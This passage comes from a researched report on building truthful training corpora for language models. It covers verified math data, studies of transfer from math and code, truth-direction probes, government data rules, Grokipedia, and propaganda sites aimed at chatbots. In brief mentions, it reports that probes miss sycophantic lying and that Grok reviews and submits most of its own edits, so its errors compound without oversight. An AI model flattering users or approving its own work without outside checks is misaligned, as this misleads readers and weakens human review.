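The developers checked their later training data more closely. They kept an AI-written solution if its final answer matched the reference answer. Because some reference answers were wrong, they had another model review the rejected solutions, which recovered 18% of the tokens that the first check would have discarded. A matching answer doesn't show that the reasoning is right, because two mistakes can cancel out and the reference answer can itself be wrong.

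For some new problems, a language model wrote both the question and a program to compute the answer. The developers ran each program again in a separate environment and kept the problem only if the result matched. Prignano and colleagues found almost no wrong answers in the problems they generated for this stage. Computing answers with a program is therefore a useful compromise between trusting a textbook and writing a formal proof, although the program can still compute the answer to a different question from the one in the text.

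### Where mathematicians disagree

A checked proof shows what follows from certain axioms, and mathematicians don't all accept the same ones. The best-known dispute is about the continuum hypothesis, which states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory can neither disprove nor prove it, provided those axioms are consistent. Some mathematicians think better axioms will settle the question, and others think it has no single answer.

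Constructive mathematicians also reject some ordinary methods of proof. One example is a famous proof that there are irrational numbers *a* and *b* for which *a*ᵇ is rational. It starts with √2 to the power √2. If that number is rational, then *a* = *b* = √2 will do. If it is irrational, then using it as *a*, with *b* = √2, gives *a*ᵇ = 2. The proof shows that one of the two pairs works but not which one. Most mathematicians accept it, but constructive mathematicians do not, because it assumes that every number is either rational or irrational even when nobody can say which. Both groups accept the claim itself, since *a* = √2 and *b* = log₂ 9 give *a*ᵇ = 3.

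The curator can handle almost all disputes over axioms by recording the axioms beside the theorem, and Lean can list the axioms that any proof written in it uses. For instance, people who disagree about whether to accept the axiom of choice can still agree that a theorem follows from it. The bare claim "the continuum hypothesis is true" doesn't specify any axioms that both sides could agree it follows from, so the curator should keep it as a contested claim, along with the arguments for and against.

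## How far training on mathematics helps with other subjects

Training on correct mathematics could make a model more truthful about other subjects in three ways. The model might pick up useful facts, learn to reason validly from facts it already has, or learn a general distinction between true and false statements that also applies to medicine or history. Most experiments with mathematics, code and formal languages measure reasoning or language skills, so a good result often doesn't show whether the model's factual answers improved.

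### What a model learns about the world

Mathlib contains many mathematical truths but not facts such as people's dates of birth. Training on such text also leaves less room for text about people and places. The best measurements of this effect come from computer code, which has the same drawback.

In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from 0% to 100%. They measured factual recall with two sets of general questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Compared with the model trained without code, recall was 3.4% lower at 25% code, 31% lower at 75% and 86% lower at 100%. Scores for reasoning in ordinary language were highest at 25% code, 3.4% above those of the model trained without code.

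What a model trained on first also mattered. A model that started on equal parts code and text, then continued on mostly text, recalled facts 4.1% better than one trained on text alone. A model that started on code alone did about 14% worse than the text-only model, even after the same switch to text. Some code may therefore help a model learn facts from ordinary text, provided its training still includes enough of that text.

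Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, found that training on code can lower performance on a task even when the code doesn't replace any ordinary text. In one version of their experiment, they trained models with 374 million parameters on 132 billion tokens of ordinary text each, and added code for some of them. Arithmetic improved, but scores on a general knowledge task fell as the share of code rose. This is weak evidence of a general effect, because the researchers chose that task from about 200 to illustrate harm, and code helped with others.

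Adding mathematics should displace little other text at realistic volumes, because the largest public collection would make up only about 2.5% of a 15-trillion-token corpus. But to make mathlib, a library of formal proofs, 1% of that corpus, a curator would have to repeat it nearly 4,000 times, displacing 150 billion tokens of other text.

### Whether reasoning carries over

Several researchers have tried "pre-pretraining", or training a model on artificial symbols before ordinary language. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) used strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a closing partner but pairs may cross, as in "([)]". Training on about 30 million tokens of brackets helped a model with 160 million parameters predict web text and recognise grammatical sentences. Longer bracket training helped less, and random strings made the model worse than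 no pre-pretraining. A pre-pretrained model with 1 billion parameters needed 33% fewer training tokens to reach the same loss as an ordinary one.

Brackets carry no information about the world, so the benefit of training on them must come from how the model processes text. Hu and colleagues found that the parts of the model that had learned to match brackets later helped it with grammar. They tested prediction, grammar and the copying of lists, but not factual accuracy.

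Logic is closer to what a curator hopes to teach. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) wrote 247 rules of inference, such as "P or Q; not P or R; therefore Q or R", and used them to generate step-by-step derivations. A model with 254 million parameters was trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of these derivations, then on about 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. It averaged 87.4% on 17 tests of skills such as changing word forms and understanding a passage. A model trained first on brackets instead averaged 80.3%, and one that skipped this first stage averaged 77.3%.

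The comparison somewhat favours pre-pretraining, because the researchers kept only tests on which at least one pre-pretrained model reached 80%. The logic and bracket models predicted ordinary text equally well, and only about 1% better than the ordinary model. The derivations also teach only which statements follow from others. Symbols such as "P" stand for nothing, and Cheng and colleagues discarded everything the model had learned about individual symbols before training it on English.

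A model that reasons well still needs facts to reason from. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the balance between facts and reasoning in an invented world of 64 things and 8 relations, which gives 512 facts of the form "relation 3 leads from thing 12 to thing 40". They trained a very small model on every fact individually, but left some facts out of its examples of multi-step reasoning. They then tested whether it could still use those facts in a chain.

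A mixture of single facts and reasoning examples worked better than either alone. Surprisingly, when the reasoning chains were longer, the best mixture usually contained a larger share of single facts. Huang and colleagues explain that long examples use more of the training budget and leave less for covering the facts. If the same holds for large models, a curator who adds long mathematical solutions to a corpus has more reason to include plenty of plain factual text.

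### Mathematics in a ten-trillion-token corpus

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, on a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens, in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*. They removed either the mathematics or the code and replaced it with more of the remaining data. Including mathematics raised scores by 37% on CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and by 11% on LiveCodeBench, another programming test. It lowered scores by 17% on CruxEval, a test of predicting what a given program will do, and by 3% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations. The benefits therefore appeared in problems that resemble mathematics and did not extend to reasoning in general.

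Zhao and colleagues also dispute the claim that code improves reasoning. Aryabumi and colleagues had counted web formatting languages and similar files as code, and these files contain a good deal of ordinary prose. Zhao and colleagues instead compared corpora with and without bare programs, keeping mixed documents in both. Including the programs lowered the average mathematics score by 14%. They attribute the earlier gains to documents that combine symbols with explanations. If they are right, a model may learn more from a well-explained textbook proof than from the same proof in Lean, which is closer to a bare program, even though only the Lean version has passed a checker.

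One experiment came close to testing whether verified text is especially useful. Aryabumi and colleagues replaced 10% of the web code in an all-code corpus with AI-written programming problems that had passed formal verification. Reasoning in ordinary language improved by 9% and programming by 45%. But the new problems were also cleaner and more instructive than web code, and the researchers did not compare them with similar unverified problems. They also did not report factual recall for this part of the study.

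### Training a finished model on mathematics

Developers also train models on mathematics after pretraining, which tests transfer to other subjects more directly. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one pretrained model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions and got a reward when the final answer was right. Another learned to imitate solutions that a stronger model had written. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

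| Test | Before | Reinforcement | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| HaluEval (recognising made-up answers) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Imitation and reinforcement both improved mathematics and science scores, but only reinforcement improved the other three scores. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's internal states and choice of words much more than reinforcement did, and these changes may have damaged abilities the model already had. They saw a similar pattern across more than 20 existing models.

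HaluEval is the closest benchmark here to a test of truthfulness, but its scores are hard to interpret. Its questions normally have two possible answers, so guessing should give about 50%. A score of 2.3% suggests that the model often failed to answer in the expected format, and the five-point gain from reinforcement could also come partly from better formatting. The results on HeadQA, a medical test, are more informative. Training on mathematics raised the HeadQA score by only 2.6 points, while the mathematics score rose by 27.4. The training problems contained no medicine, so the model presumably reasoned better about medicine it already knew.

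*WildSci* (2026) reports that training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems made it better at mathematics but not at science. Training on questions drawn from scientific papers improved both. For a curator who wants better answers about science, this favours adding scientific text over more mathematics.

### Whether "true" means the same thing inside the model

A model might represent the truth of "37 + 15 = 52" the same way it represents the truth of "Paris is in France". If so, training on one kind of statement could help with the other. Researchers look for a shared representation by training a probe, a simple classifier, on a model's internal states for one kind of statement and then testing it on another.

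Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using only 700 single-operation equations, half of them wrong. They then tested it on statements about which country a city is in, including negated and combined ones. It scored 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means it ranked every true statement above every false one. When the researchers first asked the model whether each statement was correct, the score rose to 1.0.

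Probes generalized poorly to statements that need several steps. Probes trained on single operations did much worse on equations with two or three. A probe trained on simple city statements did badly on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. Asking a model to judge correctness helps in some cases, but Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for simple recall.

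In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) used seven sets of questions to train probes to predict whether a model's own answer was right. Probes trained on one set of general knowledge questions also worked on others, but probes trained on mathematics or biology worked poorly on other subjects. Training probes on several subjects at once did not solve the problem.

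The two results are compatible because the probes measured different things. Poulis and colleagues gave the model a finished statement, whereas Azizian and colleagues tested whether an answer the model had just produced was correct. The signs that a model has miscalculated may differ from the signs that it has failed to recall a name. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a similar reconciliation, reporting that models have some truth directions that work across definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and others that work in only one area. Probes trained on these kinds of statement failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model says what the user wants to hear.

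A probe can also learn something that only correlates with truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with classifiers that see only a statement's wording. A probe trained on statements about cities correctly classified 96% of negated statements about Spanish vocabulary in one model and 99% in another, while a wording-only classifier got 50%, so the probe had learned more than phrasing. But a probe trained on statements that one number is larger than another correctly classified only 7% of "smaller than" statements in the first model and 55% in the second. In the first model, it had probably learned whether the first number was larger, which makes a "larger than" statement true but a "smaller than" statement false.

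These directions come from training. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on a model with random weights, and 1.0 on the same model after pretraining. But none of these studies compared models pretrained with and without mathematics, so they can't show that mathematics created or strengthened a shared direction.

There is some reason to doubt that training on checked proofs would make a model more truthful about other subjects. The proofs contain only true statements, and a model learns to separate true text from false by seeing examples of both. Student solutions with the mistakes marked might teach the distinction better. According to *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, a model also can't extend truthfulness to contexts in which its training data contained no true statements. If that hypothesis is right, no amount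 of correct algebra would make a model truthful about a disease when every page about that disease in its training data was wrong.

### What better reasoning can't fix

The argument "All snakes lay eggs; the adder is a snake; so the adder lays eggs" is valid, but its conclusion is false because adders give birth to live young. A model that had learned from its corpus that all snakes lay eggs would reach this false conclusion more reliably if it reasoned better.

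Suppose an answer depends on four facts and four steps of reasoning, and any mistake makes the answer wrong. If the model gets each fact and each step right 90% of the time, independently, the answer will be right 0.9⁸, or 43%, of the time. If training on mathematics made every reasoning step correct, the figure would rise to 0.9⁴, or 66%, and raising it further would require the model to get more of the facts right.

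Reasoning can help a model detect errors. If the corpus says that all snakes lay eggs but also that adders bear live young, a model that reasons well could identify the contradiction. But logic alone wouldn't show which statement to reject, and a coherent error may not contradict anything else the model has learned.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. One likely cause is that a program can check millions of mathematical answers and reward the right ones, while nobody can do the same for historical judgements at that scale. If the gap is growing, progress in mathematics is a poor guide to a model's reliability on contested questions.

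The main counterargument is that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved Qwen3-14B's answers to science questions and its understanding of ordinary passages. Many open-ended tasks also have checkable parts, such as the dates and quotations in a historical essay. And because progress on open-ended tasks is harder to measure, some of the apparent gap between them and checkable tasks may reflect poor tests. But even if the gap closes, a model that reasons well about Truman's motives will still depend on what its corpus contains about him.

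### Other text that a curator can check

Some records outside mathematics are also unusually certain, although often only their existence is certain. The amounts below are rough estimates, for comparison with a corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

| Source | What is certain | What may still be false | Amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed code | This program gave this output for this input | That the program does what its comments describe | Practically unlimited |
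| Instrument readings | The instrument reported this value at this time | That the value was accurate | 2 billion tokens a year from 10,000 weather stations |
| Official registers | The register contained this entry on this date | That the details were correct | 300 million tokens for 5 million companies |
| Statutes as enacted | The legislature passed these words on this date | Factual claims in the statute, or that it is still in force | Perhaps a few billion tokens for all countries |
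| Wikidata | The database contained this statement on this date | The statement itself | 15 billion tokens for a billion statements |

Executed code comes closest to a machine-checked proof. The curator should record the software version and any outside data, since a program that prints today's date will give a different answer tomorrow. *TRACED* (2023) describes a model trained on both the text of programs and records of what they did when they ran. Removing any one of its three training tasks made it worse at predicting how programs would run. Code can also generate true statements about a few practical matters, such as days of the week and unit conversions, but if it calculates an average income from faulty survey data, the result will be faulty too.

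Instrument readings supply many numbers but very little language. The estimate in the table assumes one temperature reading an hour, at 25 tokens each. These readings would teach a model a good deal about local climates, but the sentences would be nearly identical. A thermometer in direct sunlight gives authentic but wrong readings, so the record should include the instrument's location and calibration.

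Official registers contain facts about particular people, companies and places, which are what mathematics most obviously lacks. Some entries make the fact true. In many countries, for example, a company comes into existence when the registrar registers it. Other details are only what somebody reported. For most of its history, Britain's company register did not verify the names and addresses that companies filed. The estimate assumes 60 tokens per company. Registers of people would add more, but a curator would have to leave out much of that information because it is private.

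A statute is an excellent source for what the law said on a given day, but its factual claims deserve no special trust. For example, in 2024 the British Parliament passed an Act requiring courts to treat Rwanda as a safe country for asylum seekers, a few months after the Supreme Court found that it was not.

Wikidata covers by far the widest range of subjects and is the least certain of the five. Volunteers edit it, and many of its statements come from Wikipedia, so agreement between the two may reflect copying. A billion statements, at an assumed 15 tokens each, would be about 0.1% of the corpus. Statements that cite an outside document are better candidates for inclusion, because a curator can check them against that document.

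Even together, these sources would be too small and repetitive to replace ordinary prose. They are probably more useful for checking it. A program could compare the dates, names and places on millions of web pages with registers and databases, and flag conflicts for review. It would have to make sure that both sources are describing the same fact, because a bakery that opened in 1987 and became a registered company in 1994 can truthfully give either year, depending on the question.

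## Governments and companies that set the standard of truth

When the British Parliament declared Rwanda safe, it told courts to accept that claim as fact. Governments and companies have begun to do something similar for language models, mostly through rules about whole categories of text or answers. A curator working under such a rule needs to know what it measures, because a false text can satisfy it.

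### China's checks on training data

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on August 15, 2023, and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 7 requires providers to take effective measures to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. An earlier draft would have required providers to guarantee those qualities, which nobody could do for a web corpus.

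The Measures don't explain how to check any of this. The national cybersecurity standards committee supplied a procedure in February 2024, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed the same scheme when it took effect in November 2025. In outline, the provider does the following:

1. It samples each source before collecting from it, and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful.
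2. It samples the collected text again and applies the same limit.
3. It filters what is left with keyword lists, classifiers and human checks. The main keyword list needs at least 10,000 entries.
4. People read at least 4,000 items drawn at random from the whole corpus, and at least 96% must pass.
5. Programs check at least 10% of the corpus, and at least 98% of that must pass.

An item passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system, damage to the country's image, and false and harmful information. Other groups cover discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights. Ordinary inaccuracy appears only in the last group, which concerns services with special safety needs, such as medical advice.

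A page that gives the wrong founding date for a village passes China's screening rules for training data, but an accurate account of how soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989 would almost certainly fail, because the authorities censor the subject. Providers must also leave out information that the authorities have blocked, whether or not it is true.

The sampling is better at estimating an overall failure rate than at finding a particular problem. With 4,000 items, the margin of error around a 4% failure rate is about 0.6 percentage points. But if one document in 100,000 promoted the same fake cure, the sample would have only a 4% chance of including any of them. With a 4% failure rate, a pool of 9.7 billion documents, the size of Olmo 3's after deduplication, could pass and still contain 388 million unacceptable documents. The source bans and keyword filters probably shape the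 corpus more than the final sample does.

The effect of these rules on pretraining is hard to separate from their effect on later training, because the standard also tests finished models, which must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions they are supposed to refuse. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek echoed misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did, but either pretraining or later training could have caused the difference.

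Hannah Waight and colleagues found text from state-coordinated Chinese media in a public multilingual corpus. When they further pretrained an open model on such text, its answers about China's government became more favourable. A developer outside China who collects Chinese web pages without accounting for censorship can therefore unintentionally train a model to favour the official view.

### American purchasing rules and European disclosure

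The United States has set rules for how models answer, but only for those that federal agencies buy. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on July 23, 2025, contains two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions truthfully and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

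The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on December 11, 2025, and gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing procedures. Vendors must provide basic documentation and a way for users to report bad answers. An agency can also ask what a developer did in pretraining that affects factual accuracy, but the developer doesn't have to hand over its corpus. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms, the vendor can be liable for the cost of removing the model.

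Supporters of the order can point to a real failure in early 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of historical figures, including America's founders, with the wrong race. The order's first principle is also close to how a careful curator would treat contested claims.

Most objections concern the second principle. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma and gives no example from the political right, so critics argue that it takes a side while demanding neutrality. The order also does not specify who decides which information is reliable. An agency whose leaders reject mainstream findings on vaccines could call an accurate answer partisan, and a developer might soften the answer to avoid that charge. Maintaining a separate model for the government is expensive, so private customers might get the softened answer too. But the order limits this risk by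 letting vendors comply largely through disclosure.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but it doesn't set a standard of truth for that content. In the European Commission's July 2025 template, developers name the main public datasets they used, describe their licensed, user and AI-generated data, and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for older models.

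Lawmakers wrote this rule largely for copyright holders, but it helps anyone check whether, for example, a country's main newspapers are missing from a corpus. It reveals much less about how often the model sees each source. A developer that shows its model an encyclopedia ten times and a gossip forum once could publish the same list of domains as a developer that does the reverse. The list also doesn't show which pages a filter removed from each site.

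### Grokipedia and the plan to rewrite human knowledge

Elon Musk announced in June 2025 that his company xAI would use its model Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain on the result. Musk argued that models trained on uncorrected data absorb far too much garbage. Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Musk was planning to rewrite history to match his own views. Both concerns are reasonable, but a company that deletes what it considers errors from the whole corpus leaves the model no uncorrected text for checking the company's judgement.

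Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, lets outsiders see how Grok rewrites reference text. It opened in October 2025 with 885,279 articles, according to *What did Elon change?* (2025), which compared almost the whole site with English Wikipedia. The paper found that much of the text derived closely from Wikipedia but that the sourcing was very different. Grokipedia cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors grade as unreliable or have blacklisted, including dozens of citations to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars. Musk's objections to Wikipedia include these grades, so using them alone to judge Grokipedia would be circular. But Stormfront is clearly unreliable, and ratings by outside scholars also showed that Grokipedia relied more on low-quality sources.

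Because so much of Grokipedia comes from Wikipedia, a curator who compares sources should usually count the two as one.

*Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) reports a small test of accuracy. Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him, or one for every 175 words. He found none in Wikipedia's article about him, which has about 700 words and would contain four errors at Grokipedia's rate. Only seven of the 32 errors were details that Grok seemed to have made up. A second Grokipedia article merged him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. Both Grokipedia articles carried the label "fact-checked by Grok".

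One person's biography can't establish an error rate for all of Grokipedia. Adair also thinks Wikipedia could learn from Grokipedia, which found details in obscure places and can add balance to articles that lack it. Wikipedia's article about him, for example, contained no criticism of his work. This suggests using a model like Grok more modestly, to find missing sources and propose additions for people to check.

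Grok reviews the edits suggested on Grokipedia, and a Tow Center analysis described by Columbia Journalism Review found that it had also come to submit more than three-quarters of them. A model that is wrong about a subject can then write the article, propose a change to it and approve the change without input from a different point of view, which can turn its mistakes into coherent errors.

### What developers leave unseen

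Other developers differ widely in what they reveal. The Allen Institute for AI releases the data behind Olmo 3, so anyone can check whether a page is in it. Reflection documents its filters in detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have mostly named broad categories, such as public web pages, licensed data and AI-written text. In December 2025 the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project of researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave 13 companies an average of about 41 points out of 100. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14.

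In *Invisible Source Skew*, Klonick and DiResta (2026) argue that ordinary business decisions can change what people learn from AI without anyone intending to mislead them. They distinguish pretraining from retrieval, in which a chatbot searches the web while answering and adds the pages it finds to its input. Retrieved text can change an answer immediately, but it doesn't change what the model has learned.

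Their main example of retrieval is Reddit. It supplied an average of 3.83% of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers from July 18 to August 7, 2026, but 0.52% from August 14 to 17. OpenAI gave no public explanation for the drop. The figures come from Promptwatch, a firm that tracks AI citations, and don't measure how much Reddit text was in the model's corpus.

Their second example is Grokipedia, which stopped processing edits in late April 2026 without announcing it, as *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) had reported. The site still looked current, and by one estimate AI systems had cited its pages about 356,000 times. Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair. A curator who copied the site in August and labelled the copy with that date would have dated text from April four months too late. It is safer to label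 each article with the date of its last change than with the date of the crawl.

Only the third example is about training data. In August 2026, the bankrupt Spirit Airlines accepted Google's $10 million bid for its internal records, which include about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages. The sale was not final when Klonick and DiResta wrote about it, and Google had promised to remove personal information. They worry that models may learn how businesses work from businesses that failed, because a healthy company would never sell its emails.

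At an assumed 200 tokens per email and 20 per chat message, the records would hold about 30 billion tokens, or 0.2% of a 15-trillion-token corpus. Even at that share, Spirit's records could easily dominate the office correspondence in a model's training data, because the best-known public collection of company email, from the failed energy firm Enron, has only about half a million messages. Klonick and DiResta acknowledge that nobody knows how a buyer would weight the records, so outsiders can't measure the possible skew.

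### Sites written for chatbots

Some publishers set out to influence models. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish Russian state media and similar material in dozens of languages. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read the sites, so researchers suspected that the articles were aimed at chatbots.

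Researchers disagree about whether the pro-Russian Pravda network succeeds in getting chatbots to repeat its claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the network 33% of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots later that year and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation. Another 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a warning that the material was disputed. They concluded that the network succeeds mainly in data voids, which are topics that reliable sources hardly cover.

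The difference is partly due to the questions. NewsGuard asked about falsehoods it had already traced to the network, sometimes in leading terms, and it sells protection against such material. Its findings may still be correct, but they come from harder questions than average. Data voids more convincingly explain the answers that did repeat false claims.

Both studies mainly tested chatbots that could search the web, so neither shows how the network affected pretraining. At 500 tokens per article, the network's yearly output would be 1.8 billion tokens, or 0.012% of a 15-trillion-token corpus. That is a larger share than the one that affected a model's medical answers in the poisoning experiment, but deduplication should remove much of this output because the sites copy one another and the same state media. To measure the effect on pretraining, researchers would have to turn off the chatbots'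 search function or count the network's pages in a public corpus. As a safeguard, Ferentinos and colleagues suggest flagging any topic discussed mostly by little-known sites.

Smaller campaigns use the same approach. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a site for a fake American think tank that published more than half a million words in nine days. An advertising firm created the site with money from the Israeli government. The article warns that such text becomes part of a model's training data, but offers no evidence that this site's text did.

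A site can gain this kind of influence without bad intentions. One man, Ben Torres Ezrick, used AI agents to build the Ballot Brief, an election guide designed for chatbots as well as people. Before the November 2026 midterms, *The Washington Post* asked chatbots for voter guides to addresses in about 3,100 counties, as Duncan and Schaul (2026) report in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. The site credited a senator with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the mistake. It also combined two candidates named Robert Garcia into one person, much as Grokipedia had done with the two Bill Adairs.

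This was partly because better sources were missing. Ballotpedia, an established guide with a staff of about 90, had been accidentally blocking ChatGPT through faulty security settings. The founder of a similar AI-built site thought chatbots tended to use it because it listed its sources. If so, the chatbots selected for the appearance of reliability, as quality classifiers do.

These errors came from retrieval. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI’s election news diet*, point out that a model's training ends well before polling day, so current facts about a race have to come from the web. But the same pages can enter a later corpus. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, traced one wrong answer to a small site that placed Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district. The site's owner corrected the page, but any crawl from before then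 still contains the error. Fetching important pages again shortly before training would catch some of these corrections.

### Making the standard open to challenge

The simplest remedy for hidden choices is to publish the list of sources with their weights. Outsiders could then notice that a corpus relies on one newspaper for a whole country, or gives too much weight to a failed airline's emails. But propagandists could also use the list to choose which sites to imitate or buy. Chua (2026), in *Where Truth Lies*, adds that approved lists favour old and famous publishers, and asks who would choose the most authoritative source in Kathmandu.

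Chua would have an AI agent follow a written procedure for every site, checking details such as its age, staff, corrections policy and critics, and record the results. Readers could then dispute a particular step instead of arguing about the publisher's reputation. Because a propagandist can easily write a corrections policy, the procedure should give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake, such as a site's track record. A curator who fears that publishing everything would help attackers could promptly publish the grades and weights but give the exact detection rules only to independent auditors.

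A published list is of limited use if it changes without notice, so each decision needs a date, a reason and a link to the exact version of the text it concerns. On Grokipedia, for example, a mass rewrite in March 2026 broke the links between suggested edits and the passages they referred to, and the site then displayed some accepted edits as rejected, according to a summary by the legal website Lawfare. Keeping old versions takes little storage, but some deleted text is private or illegal to distribute. In those cases, the curator can publish the reason for removal without the text.

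Publishers and readers should also be able to appeal. They often know things the curator doesn't, as the owner of the Georgia site did once someone pointed out the error. After the *Post* told OpenAI about its findings, ChatGPT's citations of the Ballot Brief fell from 22% to 4% of answers. That drop is encouraging, but few people can get a company's attention the way a national newspaper can.

An appeals system also needs someone to run it. PPC Land's *Grokipedia halts edits on April 24 leaving 13,002 suggestions stuck* (2026) reports that Grokipedia used to decide on suggested edits in about three minutes, then left 13,002 unanswered. Readers had tried for weeks to add that SpaceX had sold shares to the public, according to an extract on Masnick and Moody's site Techdirt. If one in a million of the Olmo 3 pool's web documents led to an appeal, the curator would face 9,700 appeals, which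 would take one person more than five years at an hour each. Organised groups could file many more. Grouping appeals about the same claim and requiring new evidence would keep the work manageable. A successful appeal changes the corpus straight away, but a finished model needs more training before it reflects the change.

All three remedies still leave one organisation in charge of the final decision. The alternative is for people who disagree to prepare several corpora, so that users can compare the resulting models. This protects against one government or owner controlling what every model learns, and makes a mistaken consensus less likely to remove a correct minority view everywhere. But it is expensive, and people may simply choose the model that agrees with them. The corpora also aren't independent if their makers start from the same crawl and use the same AI judge.

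Separate corpora make most sense for contested claims. Curators with different views could share the text about settled matters and vary only the sources and weights for disputed ones. They could then train a small model on each version at modest cost. If the models gave different answers about minimum wages, users would see how much the choice of sources mattered. Different answers about a boiling point or a date of death would be a reason to look for an error in one of the versions.

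## Testing the model and correcting the corpus

To find out whether a truth filter works, a curator needs two models whose training differs only in the false documents the filter caught. Comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one isn't enough, because filtering also shrinks the corpus, narrows its topics and makes its style more formal, and any of these changes could raise or lower a test score.

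### Two models that differ only in the filter

One design removes the same amount of text from both corpora:

1. Run the filter and list the documents it flags as false.
2. Pair each flagged document with an unflagged one that has a similar topic, length, date and level of formality.
3. Train one model without the flagged documents and the other without their unflagged partners. Keep the size, the order of the text and all later training the same.
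4. Give both models the same questions, before and after the later training.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which a coin flip decided which document of each matched pair a model would see. Some flagged documents will have no good match, because nobody writes serious pages about certain invented diseases. The curator should leave those documents out of the comparison and report how many were left out.

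Filtering a corpus can introduce a confound that experimenters can easily miss. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models to see how text about AI affects their behaviour. They filtered out 9.3% of the pretraining text and replaced it by repeating documents they had kept. Both corpora had 500 billion tokens, but the filtered one had only 453.5 billion unique tokens, so the model trained on it also saw less varied text.

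### How many questions the test needs

Suppose the control model answers 60% of questions correctly and the filtered model answers 63%. By the usual standards, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. If each model answered a separate set of questions, each set would need

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.63 × 0.37) / 0.03² ≈ 4,100 questions.

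Giving both models the same questions is more efficient, because only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If these make up 15% of the total (9% that only the filtered model gets right and 6% that only the control does), the number falls to

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15 / 0.03² ≈ 1,300.

If the models differ on 25% of questions, the test needs about 2,200.

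The questions should cover different facts, because ten questions about one treaty provide much less information than one question about each of ten treaties. They should also mostly cover subjects where the filter removed something. If only a tenth of them do, a 30-point improvement on those questions will raise the overall score by just three points. A separate set about untouched subjects can show whether the filter did any harm.

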